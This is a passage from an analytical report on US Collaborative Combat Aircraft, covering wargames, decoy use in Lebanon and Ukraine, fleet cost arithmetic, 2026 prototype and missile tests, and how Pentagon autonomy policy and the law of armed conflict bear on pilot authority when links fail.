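The Mitchell Institute's work is also not fully independent evidence for the Air Force's case. In 2021 a senior general said that extensive analysis showed the existing fighter fleet would fail in a war over Taiwan. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* points out that some of that analysis came from the institute.

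The Air Force held its own wargame in March 2026, with more than 150 participants and computer models to help judge the results. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports no findings about unmanned aircraft. In June, the Mitchell Institute held a game set in 2036, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described in *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict* (2026).

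Other institutes have studied the same problem without wargames. CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* uses a simple model to compare ways of basing CCAs during an invasion of Taiwan. Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, considered networks of cheap drones that keep working despite losses until the enemy runs out of interceptor missiles. Their employer, RAND, which has a division funded by the Air Force, has since concluded that many steps remain before American forces can use large numbers of unmanned systems to their full potential.

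### Decoys in Lebanon and Ukraine

Israel's attack on Syrian air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on 9 June 1982 is the classic case of unmanned aircraft drawing fire. Israel first sent decoys that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the decoys, which gave away the batteries' positions and used up missiles. Manned aircraft then attacked. By most accounts, Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day without losing a manned aircraft to them.

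The decoys were only part of Israel's plan, which also included reconnaissance drones and effective jamming, and the Syrians had left many batteries in the same places for a long time. The case shows that decoys can help protect crews, but not how many aircraft Israel would have lost without them.

Russia has used decoys on a far larger scale against Ukraine. Since 2024 it has sent cheap foam and plywood drones, such as the Gerbera, alongside its armed Shahed drones. By the end of that year, decoys reportedly made up about half of the drones in some raids. A Gerbera costs an estimated $10,000 or so. Russia therefore gains from the exchange if Ukraine fires a missile worth several hundred thousand dollars at one, but gains much less if a gun crew shoots it down.

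In both wars, people accepted before launch that the decoys were unlikely to return. No decoy calculated whether to risk its own loss to reduce the danger to a pilot, so neither case is evidence about software that decides during a flight to sacrifice an aircraft. The decoys were also much cheaper than a CCA. If a manned fighter costs about $90 million and a CCA costs a third of that, one CCA costs about as much as 3,000 Gerberas.

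### Russia's loss of an S-70

The S-70 is a large Russian unmanned combat aircraft intended to fly with manned fighters, and Russia is thought to have built only a few. One crashed in Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka on 5 October 2024, and videos appeared to show a Russian fighter shooting it down. The usual explanation is that its operators lost control of it and Russia destroyed it to keep Ukraine from capturing it intact. Russia has not published an account confirming this, so the original fault could have been in the radio link, the software or the aircraft itself.

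If the explanation is right, the failure forced a manned Russian fighter to fly close to the front to destroy an aircraft that was meant to keep pilots out of danger. Ukraine also recovered wreckage that could reveal how the aircraft was built.

An air force that expects an unmanned aircraft to come down in enemy territory should therefore add the value of the aircraft's secrets to its purchase price. In the earlier example of the expected-loss rule, the fighter and its pilot had to be worth at least 2.67 times as much as the unmanned aircraft. If the secrets are worth half the purchase price, the fighter and pilot must be worth at least four times the purchase price.

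### Can an air force afford to lose them?

The aircraft that players used most freely in the games were built for one flight, but the first real CCAs are reusable and probably more expensive. At the $2 million to $15 million each assumed in the 2023 game, the 402 CCA-5s for the first two days would cost $0.8 billion to $6 billion. At $30 million each, 402 aircraft would cost about $12 billion.

The White House has asked for nearly $1 billion to begin buying CCAs in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. At $30 million each, that would buy at most about 33 aircraft. ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force wants 500 ready for combat by 2032. Manufacturers would have to deliver about 77 a year to reach 500 between the production contracts of June 2026 and the end of 2032, so spending would have to rise well above the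 2027 request.

A reusable aircraft is cheap to operate only if it usually comes back. The table is for a hypothetical fleet of 500 aircraft priced at $30 million each. The fleet makes 100 flights a day and keeps 400 aircraft in reserve to replace losses. The table leaves out fuel, repairs and new deliveries.

| Chance of loss on each flight | Average flights per aircraft, including the last | Aircraft cost per flight | Time until the reserve runs out |
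|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $0.3 million | 400 days |
| 5% | 20 | $1.5 million | 80 days |
| 20% | 5 | $6 million | 20 days |
| 80% | 1.25 | $24 million | 5 days |

At a 5% chance of loss per flight, the fleet can fight for months, although it loses about five aircraft a day and factories replace only six or seven a month. At 20%, each flight of a reusable aircraft costs as much on average as a $6 million single-flight aircraft. Above that risk, the single-flight aircraft is the better buy if both can do the same job. The players in the 2023 wargame similarly used expendable CCAs against intact defences and brought in more of the reusable ones later.

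The last row uses the 0.8 chance of loss from the earlier example of an aircraft protecting a fighter. An air force can accept that risk occasionally to save a pilot, but a fleet that flew every mission at that risk would use up its reserve in less than a week. In practice, aircraft would probably run out sooner, because the 500 would not all be in one region, and some would be under repair or destroyed at their bases.

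Missiles may run out before aircraft do. If each of the 100 daily flights fired two air-to-air missiles, the fleet would use 1,400 in a week, and the manned fighters would draw on the same stocks. A CCA without missiles can still act as a decoy, but $30 million is a very high price for that role.

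## Flight tests and exercises

The wargames started from the assumption that unmanned aircraft could follow broad orders and fire when a person told them to. Flight tests show how much of this has been done with real aircraft, but the announcements can make a test sound more complete than it was. For example, a "live-fire" test may involve a real missile and a simulated target. In several well-known tests of software for unmanned aircraft, the aircraft had a pilot on board.

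### Early tests

In the Have Raider tests of the 2010s, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory used a crewed F-16 to stand in for an unmanned aircraft. In the first series, software kept the F-16 in formation with a manned leader, flew it off to attack a ground target and brought it back. In the second, which Lockheed Martin described in 2017, software planned the attack and changed the plan when threats appeared, equipment failed or communications dropped out. Software controlled only one aircraft, so the tests did not involve dividing work among unmanned aircraft. The favourable account of the results comes from Lockheed Martin itself.

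The laboratory next developed Skyborg, software meant to run on different makes of unmanned aircraft. It first flew in April 2021 on a small Kratos jet called the UTAP-22, for a little over two hours. Two months later it flew on General Atomics' larger MQ-20. These flights mainly tested basic flying. The software followed navigation commands, stayed inside its permitted airspace and kept within the aircraft's limits while people monitored it.

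DARPA ran a harder test with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train programs that flew the aircraft. In September 2023, one of these programs fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the safety pilots did not have to take over. Neither side fired a weapon, and officials have not said who won. The test shows that software can handle a demanding task in a single aircraft, but the program had no teammates to direct or protect.

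### The two CCA prototypes in 2026

The CCA prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, nicknamed Vengeance, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, nicknamed Fury. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft, so one company's software may fly another company's jet. The software must follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned standard for how software and aircraft connect.

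The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reported that by February 2026 outside companies had begun flight tests of their software on both prototypes, RTX Collins on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. The evidence is better for the YFQ-42A. Particle.news' *Air Force Validates Open-Architecture Autonomy Across CCA Prototypes* reported that the Collins program, Sidekick, controlled that aircraft during a four-hour flight, under a ground operator's commands. It also reported that Anduril had installed Shield AI's program but only expected to fly with it "very soon".

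A shared standard makes it easier to move a program from one aircraft to another, but it doesn't guarantee that aircraft running different programs can work as a team. An election produces one coordinator only if all members follow the same rules. If U1's software allows one vote per term and U2's lets a member change its vote, the two aircraft may identify different winners.

In April, a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off, and General Atomics did not fly the type again for about six weeks. Flights resumed in May with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Also in April, the Experimental Operations Unit, which prepares CCAs for service, finished an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* describes several flights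 to test procedures for operating and supplying a CCA in a contested area.

#### Production orders

On 17 June the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The contracts cover the first three batches. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, told reporters that each company's share would depend partly on how well it delivered.

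The goal for 2032 is 500 or more. If the Air Force has 150 at the end of 2030, the manufacturers will have to deliver the other 350 in two years, or 175 a year, more than twice the average of 77 calculated earlier. In November, five months after the contract, General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) stated that the company was still building the aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans matured. The 500 and the 1,000 are plans that Congress can change.

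The June contracts also set up a contest for the mission software. Six companies may compete for orders over six years, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, received money for the first six-month round. The Air Force intends to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if operators find the software useful. Choosing one main supplier would make it less likely that aircraft in the same team follow different rules. However, the software in the first operational CCAs may then differ from anything that flew in 2026, so this year's test results may not carry over.

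#### The first missile

In July a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, a radar-guided air-to-air AIM-120. The missile was inert and the target was digital, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's description of the test. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards, and the company's Lattice software received a track of the target, a running record of its position and movement. An operator then told the aircraft to engage, and it fired. Anduril did not say whether the operator was on the ground or in another aircraft. The operator chose to attack, and the test didn't require the YFQ-44A to search for an enemy because the software received the target's track.

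The software handled the steps between the order and the launch. General Dale White, who oversees several major weapons programmes, said that CCAs could carry out this sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which quotes him, also states that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously. Only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon, and the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times".

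The Air Force cannot keep that last promise during a partition. A successful launch over a working link does not show what an aircraft would do if the link failed just after the operator approved an attack.

An inert missile and a digital target are sensible choices for a first attempt. The test could still confirm that the missile left the aircraft safely and that the operator's command produced the right action. The Air Force also wanted measurements from a real launch to check its computer models. But a test against a digital target can't show whether the aircraft and missile would have hit a real one.

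#### Orders from the ground and from the cockpit

In August five companies took portable prototype control stations to Springfield, Ohio, where the U.S. Air Force tested them in conditions like those crews might face at a temporary wartime base. These trials and the search for cockpit controls suggest that the Air Force wants people in different places to be able to direct the same aircraft.

In October, the F-22 pilot mentioned earlier gave the orders. The YFQ-44A actually manoeuvred but only simulated its combat tasks, ExecutiveGov reported. An F-22 pilot had already given orders to an MQ-20 at Edwards by February, according to Particle.news' *Air Force CCA Program Enters Weapons Testing as F-22–Drone Teaming Advances*. The October test extended this to an aircraft that the Air Force has ordered for combat. That test comes closer than the missile launch to how pilots are supposed to use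 CCAs.

#### The second missile

The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November from the Navy's China Lake range. General Atomics announced the test on 30 November, and Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported the next day that the target was again digital. The main novelty was that the missile came out of a bay inside the aircraft. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings, where radar can detect them more easily.

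The team had prepared with flights in which the aircraft carried inert weapons without releasing them. These flights tested the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon and whether it carried out operator commands precisely, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. As in July, software was supposed to carry out a person's order to fire. The accounts of the November test give no sign that the aircraft chose the target or shared the attack with another unmanned aircraft.

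#### Emerald Flag

The CCAs' first large exercise, Emerald Flag, was due to take place in Florida in December. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that the aircraft had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force confirmed the departure but not how many aircraft left. Public flight-tracking data showed two of each type landing at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The trip is about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres), and the prototypes can't refuel in the air, so it offers some evidence of their range.

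In September Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the Experimental Operations Unit, had said that in the exercise CCAs would join older and newer manned fighters in a mock attack on enemy air power, and that the Air Force would try the whole chain of steps with real CCAs for the first time. He expected the CCA part to be small but hoped it would build trust and answer practical questions, such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

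If pilots mark targets with a button, people will make at least part of the decision to engage. Software could still choose which of several CCAs attacks the marked target, and four aircraft would be enough to test that. The Air Force had not published any results from Emerald Flag by 3 December, so this report can describe only the plan and a long delivery flight.

The exercise usually concentrates on networks and on command and control. Trevithick and Altman note that the American services also want to pass control of their CCAs to one another during an operation. This raises a version of the election problem for human operators. If a Navy operator hands U3 to an Air Force pilot and the link fails during the handover, both may think they are in charge of it, or neither may.

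### Tests in other countries

Australia and Turkey fired missiles at real targets from unmanned combat aircraft before the United States fired one from a CCA. In December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 fired from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat.

In Boeing's account of that test, one MQ-28 flew with two manned aircraft, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, which carries a large radar and a crew of operators. The fighter supplied the information about the target. The MQ-28, which carried the missile, adjusted its own position, and an operator on the E-7A gave permission to fire. Dividing the work this way can keep the E-7A far from danger, but if the link to it were lost, the team would have no authority to attack, even if the other two aircraft were undamaged.

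The MQ-28 also took part in a large exercise before the CCAs did, joining Valiant Shield 26 in the Pacific earlier in 2026. The Experimental Operations Unit was involved, although the MQ-28 is not part of the CCA programme.

In Turkey, Baykar's Kizilelma launched two Gökdoğan missiles in late 2025, one at a real target drone. According to Baykar, the aircraft found and tracked the drone with its own radar. If so, it did more of the targeting itself than the YFQ-44A, which received a track. Baykar's publicity emphasized the radar and the hit much more than who approved the shot. In December 2025, Baykar also said that two Kizilelmas had flown in close formation under software control. Close formation requires precise flying, but the aircraft don't have to divide up tasks.

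China has released few test results, but it displayed several types of large unmanned combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Two months later its air force released film of one of them, the GJ-11, flying near a J-20 fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft. The film is good evidence that China can fly the three together, but it does not show whether someone in the J-20 was giving the GJ-11 orders or the GJ-11 was following a route loaded before take-off. China has also built a two-seat J-20. Many Western analysts expect the second crew member to direct unmanned aircraft, but they are inferring this from the extra seat.

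In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing let a program fly a Gripen E fighter in 2025 with a pilot on board. In one of three flights, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The companies said that the program carried out the manoeuvres for a long-range fight and signalled when the pilot should fire. The pilot thus still decided whether to fire but relied on the program for the timing, much as the participants in the F-16 simulator relied on advice about targets.

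### Flights with several unmanned aircraft

A test needs at least two unmanned aircraft to provide evidence about decisions within a team. The table lists public examples as the armed forces and companies involved described them.

| Test | Real unmanned aircraft | Who gave the orders | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, United States, 2016 | 103 very small drones | People on the ground | Kept the swarm together without a leader |
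| Airbus, Baltic Sea, 2018 | 5 target drones | A commander in a manned aircraft | Flew the drones as a group |
| CODE, United States, 2018 | Up to 6 small drones | A mission commander, while communications worked | Divided up the commander's objectives |
| Skyborg, United States, 2021 | 2 MQ-20s | Operators on the ground | Coordinated the flight of the two jets |
| XQ-58A trial, United States, 2025 | 2 for each fighter | The pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E | Flew with the fighters in an air combat exercise |
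| MQ-28 trial, Australia, 2025 | 2, with a third simulated | An operator on an E-7A | Flew a mission against an airborne target |
| US Navy trial, 2025 | 2 target drones | A simulated F/A-18 | Defended patrol areas against simulated aircraft |

#### Sharing out targets

CODE, a DARPA programme, provides the best public evidence that unmanned aircraft have shared out targets in flight. In tests in Arizona, up to six real drones flew with up to 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave them objectives, and the drones exchanged information, divided the objectives among themselves and searched for targets behind simulated air defences. Some targets appeared without warning. DARPA reported that the drones kept pursuing the commander's objectives without further orders when the testers cut or disrupted communications.

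That is close to the situation of U3, U4 and U5 after a partition. But the drones were small propeller aircraft and their attacks were simulated, so nobody had to settle who would approve a real attack once the commander was out of contact. DARPA's summary also doesn't give the figures needed to compare the drones' choices with the best possible assignment. In 2020 General Atomics put the CODE software on an MQ-20, which searched for other aircraft in coordination with five simulated partners. That brought the method to a jet, but because only one aircraft was real, the radio links between team members were partly simulated too.

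Guided bombs have also divided up targets, in a US programme called Golden Horde. In a December 2020 test, an F-16 released two bombs that exchanged data and together picked the two most important targets under rules that planners had loaded beforehand. They missed both and flew to a safe default point instead, because they had the wrong software and the new instructions never reached their steering. The Air Force reported better results in 2021. The 2020 failure shows a weakness in most simulations of target assignment, which assume that an aircraft will go where the plan sends it.

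#### Replacing a coordinator

The public descriptions of the tests in the table do not include a coordinator dropping out and another aircraft replacing it. In most of the tests a person assigned the tasks, so the team had no coordinator to lose. The Perdix drones had no single coordinator either. They all shared in the decisions, and the group adjusted when drones joined or left. Because they weighed only about 300 grams each and carried no weapons, duplicated orders would matter far less to them than to a team of CCAs.

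The published CCA tests do not show how long jets take to elect a leader when their radio links fade as they turn. Designers still have to estimate this from results on servers and in simulations. The closest substitute for flight data from jets is still Oğuz's experiment with small drones and ground robots.

#### Giving up an aircraft

None of these accounts describes software choosing an unmanned aircraft to sacrifice for a manned one. Air forces often destroy unmanned aircraft on purpose, such as the old F-16s that the US Air Force has converted into targets, but people select those aircraft before take-off and their loss does not protect anyone.

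An exercise could test the decision to sacrifice an unmanned aircraft without destroying one. The CCA missile tests used digital targets, and an exercise could likewise use a digital threat to a real fighter. The referees would declare the protecting aircraft lost and silence its radio. If that aircraft was the coordinator, the others would have to elect a new one in flight, and the referees could time how long the pilot went without a coordinated team.

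The CODE tests show that a team can divide up objectives. There is no public record of tests in which a team elects a leader or sacrifices an aircraft, but an air force may already have run them in secret. The US Air Force won't publish even the price of a CCA, which Helfrich said is classified, and it has much better reasons to hide its rules for sacrificing aircraft.

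## Law and policy on the pilot's authority

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is public, although an air force can keep its rules for sacrificing aircraft secret. The policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both weapons that can choose their own targets and weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen. It binds the armed forces but is not a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

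The department issued the first version in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made the approval procedure clearer without adding major limits. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline was in early September. A new version may therefore have replaced the 2023 text and changed some of the rules described below.

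### What the directive requires

The 2023 directive requires designs that leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", nor does it require a human in the loop for every attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the standard vague on purpose because the right level depends on the situation. A pilot who approves each shot exercises judgement, and so may a commander who decides when and where to activate a weapon that finds its own targets.

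The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is less strict than many people believe. The phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the 2023 revision did not add it. Officials still use the phrase. One said in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Air Force has also promised that only a human operator will decide whether a CCA releases a weapon. Officials could drop either promise without amending the directive. The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, already describes an expected shift from humans starting actions to AI starting them while humans monitor it.

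The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not required |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can stop it | The weapon | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous, with nobody able to stop it | The weapon | Required if it uses lethal or kinetic force |

An operator may select a single aircraft or a "specific target group", which means a discrete group such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. A pilot can therefore approve an attack on the four fighters approaching from the north, but a weapon set to attack any enemy fighter would be autonomous. Once the pilot has selected the four, software may track them, rank them and time the shots, so a coordinator that only assigns those targets to aircraft in the team doesn't make the weapons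 autonomous.

Enemy aircraft may leave the group that the pilot approved for attack. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, which raises the question of whether the drones may still hunt for individual tanks. Aircraft scatter much faster. Two fighters flying in opposite directions at 250 metres per second are 30 kilometres apart after a minute. If two of the four leave and two others arrive, U4 finds four hostile aircraft, as expected, but the pilot approved attacks on only two of them. The directive does not specify how closely software must track the original group.

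A weapon's category also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision, so in practice they serve as semi-autonomous weapons. A software setting might change a CCA's category without visibly changing the aircraft.

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. They check that operators can exercise judgement over it, that tests against an enemy who tries to interfere have been planned or carried out, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change in its algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

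Outsiders cannot judge how strict these reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon with the news site. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and to limit the waivers.

### When the link fails

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications, but some of its general rules apply. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator. The directive also lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure. Designers must reduce to an acceptable level the risk that such failures cause unintended attacks.

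Suppose the pilot authorizes U4 to attack a hostile aircraft, H1, within the next two minutes and inside a marked area. Ten seconds later the link fails. U4 may continue, because a person has selected the target and the limits still hold. If H1 leaves the area or the two minutes run out, U4 must break off, because it can't get the new instructions it would need to continue.

The 2012 version was more explicit. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft lost communications, it was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 definitions lead to much the same result, because a weapon that selected and attacked such a target would no longer be semi-autonomous. But the old clause was easier to test, because an engineer could switch off the radio and see whether the aircraft attacked a target no operator had selected.

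### The law of armed conflict

An attack that meets the directive's requirements must also comply with the law of armed conflict. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it but accepts similar duties under customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

Distinction means armed forces may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

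Additional Protocol I does not require a human to approve each shot, but it requires judgements that software may be unable to make. The UN human rights office has raised this concern, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Proportionality is especially hard to program. The expected-loss rule for sacrifices measures every aircraft on one scale, but no treaty provides a common scale for comparing civilian lives with a destroyed radar.

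Air combat over the open sea is one of the easier cases because few civilians are nearby. The main danger is to airliners. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People decided to fire, so human approval does not guarantee that an attack will hit a lawful target.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

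The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed limiting the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, restricting how long and over what area they operate, and ensuring that a human can intervene in time. Most air combat could meet the limit on targets, because a hostile fighter is plainly military. But a team cut off from all human contact could not meet the requirement for human intervention.

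Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some formal meetings had already been cancelled because of Russia's objections to the rules of procedure.

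The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. The agreement creates no new restrictions (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

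A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations. Because support is so broad, some observers think states should prepare for talks outside the convention, where one country could not block a treaty. But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and those that build the most advanced unmanned combat aircraft might stay out. The UN talks are therefore unlikely to change what CCAs are allowed to do before 2028.

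### Can a coordinator inherit the pilot's authority?

An aircraft elected as coordinator cannot take over the authority to engage targets, because the directive defines an operator as a person and the law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states. The White House memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command.

However, a new coordinator can carry out an approval the pilot has given. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on H1, and U1, the coordinator, assigns it to U4 but is then shot down. U2 becomes coordinator and reassigns the attack to U5. The approval could still hold, because the pilot selected the target and left the choice of attacker to the software. It would be doubtful if U5 had to fire towards a town, because the pilot judged the risk for an attack from another direction. The pilot can avoid this doubt by stating with each approval which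 aircraft may use it, for how long and from where.

The team also has to store the approval with the task. If it doesn't, U2 may not know that the pilot approved the attack. Two coordinators on opposite sides of a partition might also use the same approval and each send an aircraft to attack H1.

A commander could name a second pilot, or an operator on another aircraft, to approve attacks if the first pilot is out of reach. After a partition, U3, U4 and U5 would then need a link to any authorised person instead of one particular fighter. There is already an example of approval from outside the fighter, since an operator on an E-7A approved the shot in the Australian missile test. But a list of human successors has the same weakness as a list of aircraft when links fail, so the commander should decide in advance which attacks each person may approve.

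### Defending the fighter without its pilot

Suppose a partition has cut off U3, U4 and U5, and U3's sensors detect a missile heading for the fighter. U3 could shoot at the missile but cannot get the pilot's approval.

One of the directive's exemptions nearly covers this case. It waives senior review for autonomous weapons that defend a crewed aircraft, ship or vehicle against attacks that are "time-critical" or meant to overwhelm its defences. The weapon may be elsewhere on the network, so it could be on an unmanned aircraft, but an operator must supervise it and it may target only materiel (military equipment). A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, without requiring the attack to be time-critical. As written, the directive therefore gives U3 slightly more freedom to defend U4 than to defend the pilot.

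Both exemptions require an operator who can stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage, so neither applies if nobody can communicate with U3. The department could still approve U3 for unsupervised defence through the full senior review. Officials and commanders would then have accepted before take-off that U3 might fire without an operator's approval.

American rules of engagement on self-defence recognise a commander's right and duty to defend the unit, and a human wingman could rely on this to shoot at the missile. U3 is neither a commander nor a pilot, so a person has to decide beforehand whether its software may fire in such a case.

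The argument for allowing it is much stronger against the missile than against the hostile fighter that launched it. The missile has nobody on board and will reach its target within seconds. The hostile fighter may have a crew, and shooting it down does not necessarily stop a missile already in the air.

A partition also makes friendly fire more likely, because U3 no longer receives the manned fighter's position. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the coming update to the directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. Friendly fire has happened with weapons that have less autonomy. In 2003 an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's operators fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's crew members.

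### Does a sacrifice need approval?

The directive does not require a person to approve the loss of an unmanned aircraft as such. Its rules on human judgement concern the use of force, and an aircraft that flies into a missile's path without firing does not use force. The law of armed conflict also has no general rule against a state sacrificing its own equipment.

If the unmanned aircraft fires at a hostile aircraft to protect the fighter, the shot requires the same care as any other attack, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence". Ramming a hostile aircraft, as the escorts did in one simulation, is also a use of force and would probably kill anyone on board.

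Sacrificing an unmanned aircraft can harm people on the ground even if it fires no weapons. A falling combat aircraft may weigh several tonnes and carry fuel and live missiles. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas. A decoy is itself a military objective, and if it draws missiles over a city, it moves the danger from the pilot to the people below.

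Suppose U1 would cut the fighter's risk from 0.4 to 0.1 but would probably crash into a town, while U3 would cut the risk only to 0.2 but would fall into the sea. If the two aircraft are equally valuable and equally likely to be lost, the expected-loss rule selects U1, because it counts only the fighter and the team's own aircraft. Lawyers disagree about how much extra risk a pilot must accept to spare civilians, but any acceptable rule must count the danger to the town.

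The pilot would rarely have time to examine a map during a missile attack. The commander could instead approve sacrifices in advance, specifying where the team may risk an aircraft, how many it may lose, and whether it must spare any that carry secret equipment. The pilot could keep a veto, but the team would not have to wait for an answer. Advance approval is easier to defend for a sacrifice than for an attack, because the pilot could die while the team waits, and a mistaken sacrifice over empty sea would destroy only an unmanned aircraft.

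### How much should the pilot decide?

People who want to keep a human role disagree about when the human should decide. The pilot might approve each attack, supervise the team and veto attacks, or rely on limits a commander set before the flight. These arrangements differ most when the pilot does not respond.

| Arrangement | If the pilot is busy | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot approves each attack | The attack waits | The team cannot start new attacks |
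| The pilot supervises and can veto | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead, unless the software treats a lost link as a veto |
| A commander sets limits before the flight | The attack goes ahead within the limits | The attack goes ahead within the limits |

Accountability is the best argument for having a person approve each attack, because investigators can then ask one identifiable person what he knew and why he agreed. Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, describes a division of labour from DARPA that suits this arrangement. The human plans the engagement and selects the targets, and the software handles the manoeuvres.

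But the pilot may approve an attack without properly considering it. In the earlier example, the pilot needed 40 seconds to check five requests and had only 30. If he approves all five, he is formally responsible for at least one decision that he had no time to make.

The argument for supervision with a veto is speed. SETA's *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion piece, cites studies in which AI tools produced battle plans about 400 times faster than people. The revised targeting doctrine goes further and says that fast wars may require "completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. The studies cited by SETA measured only planning, and an Air Force general quoted in the piece expects that people will still have to check the plans, so the figure does not show that a team can safely attack 400 times faster.

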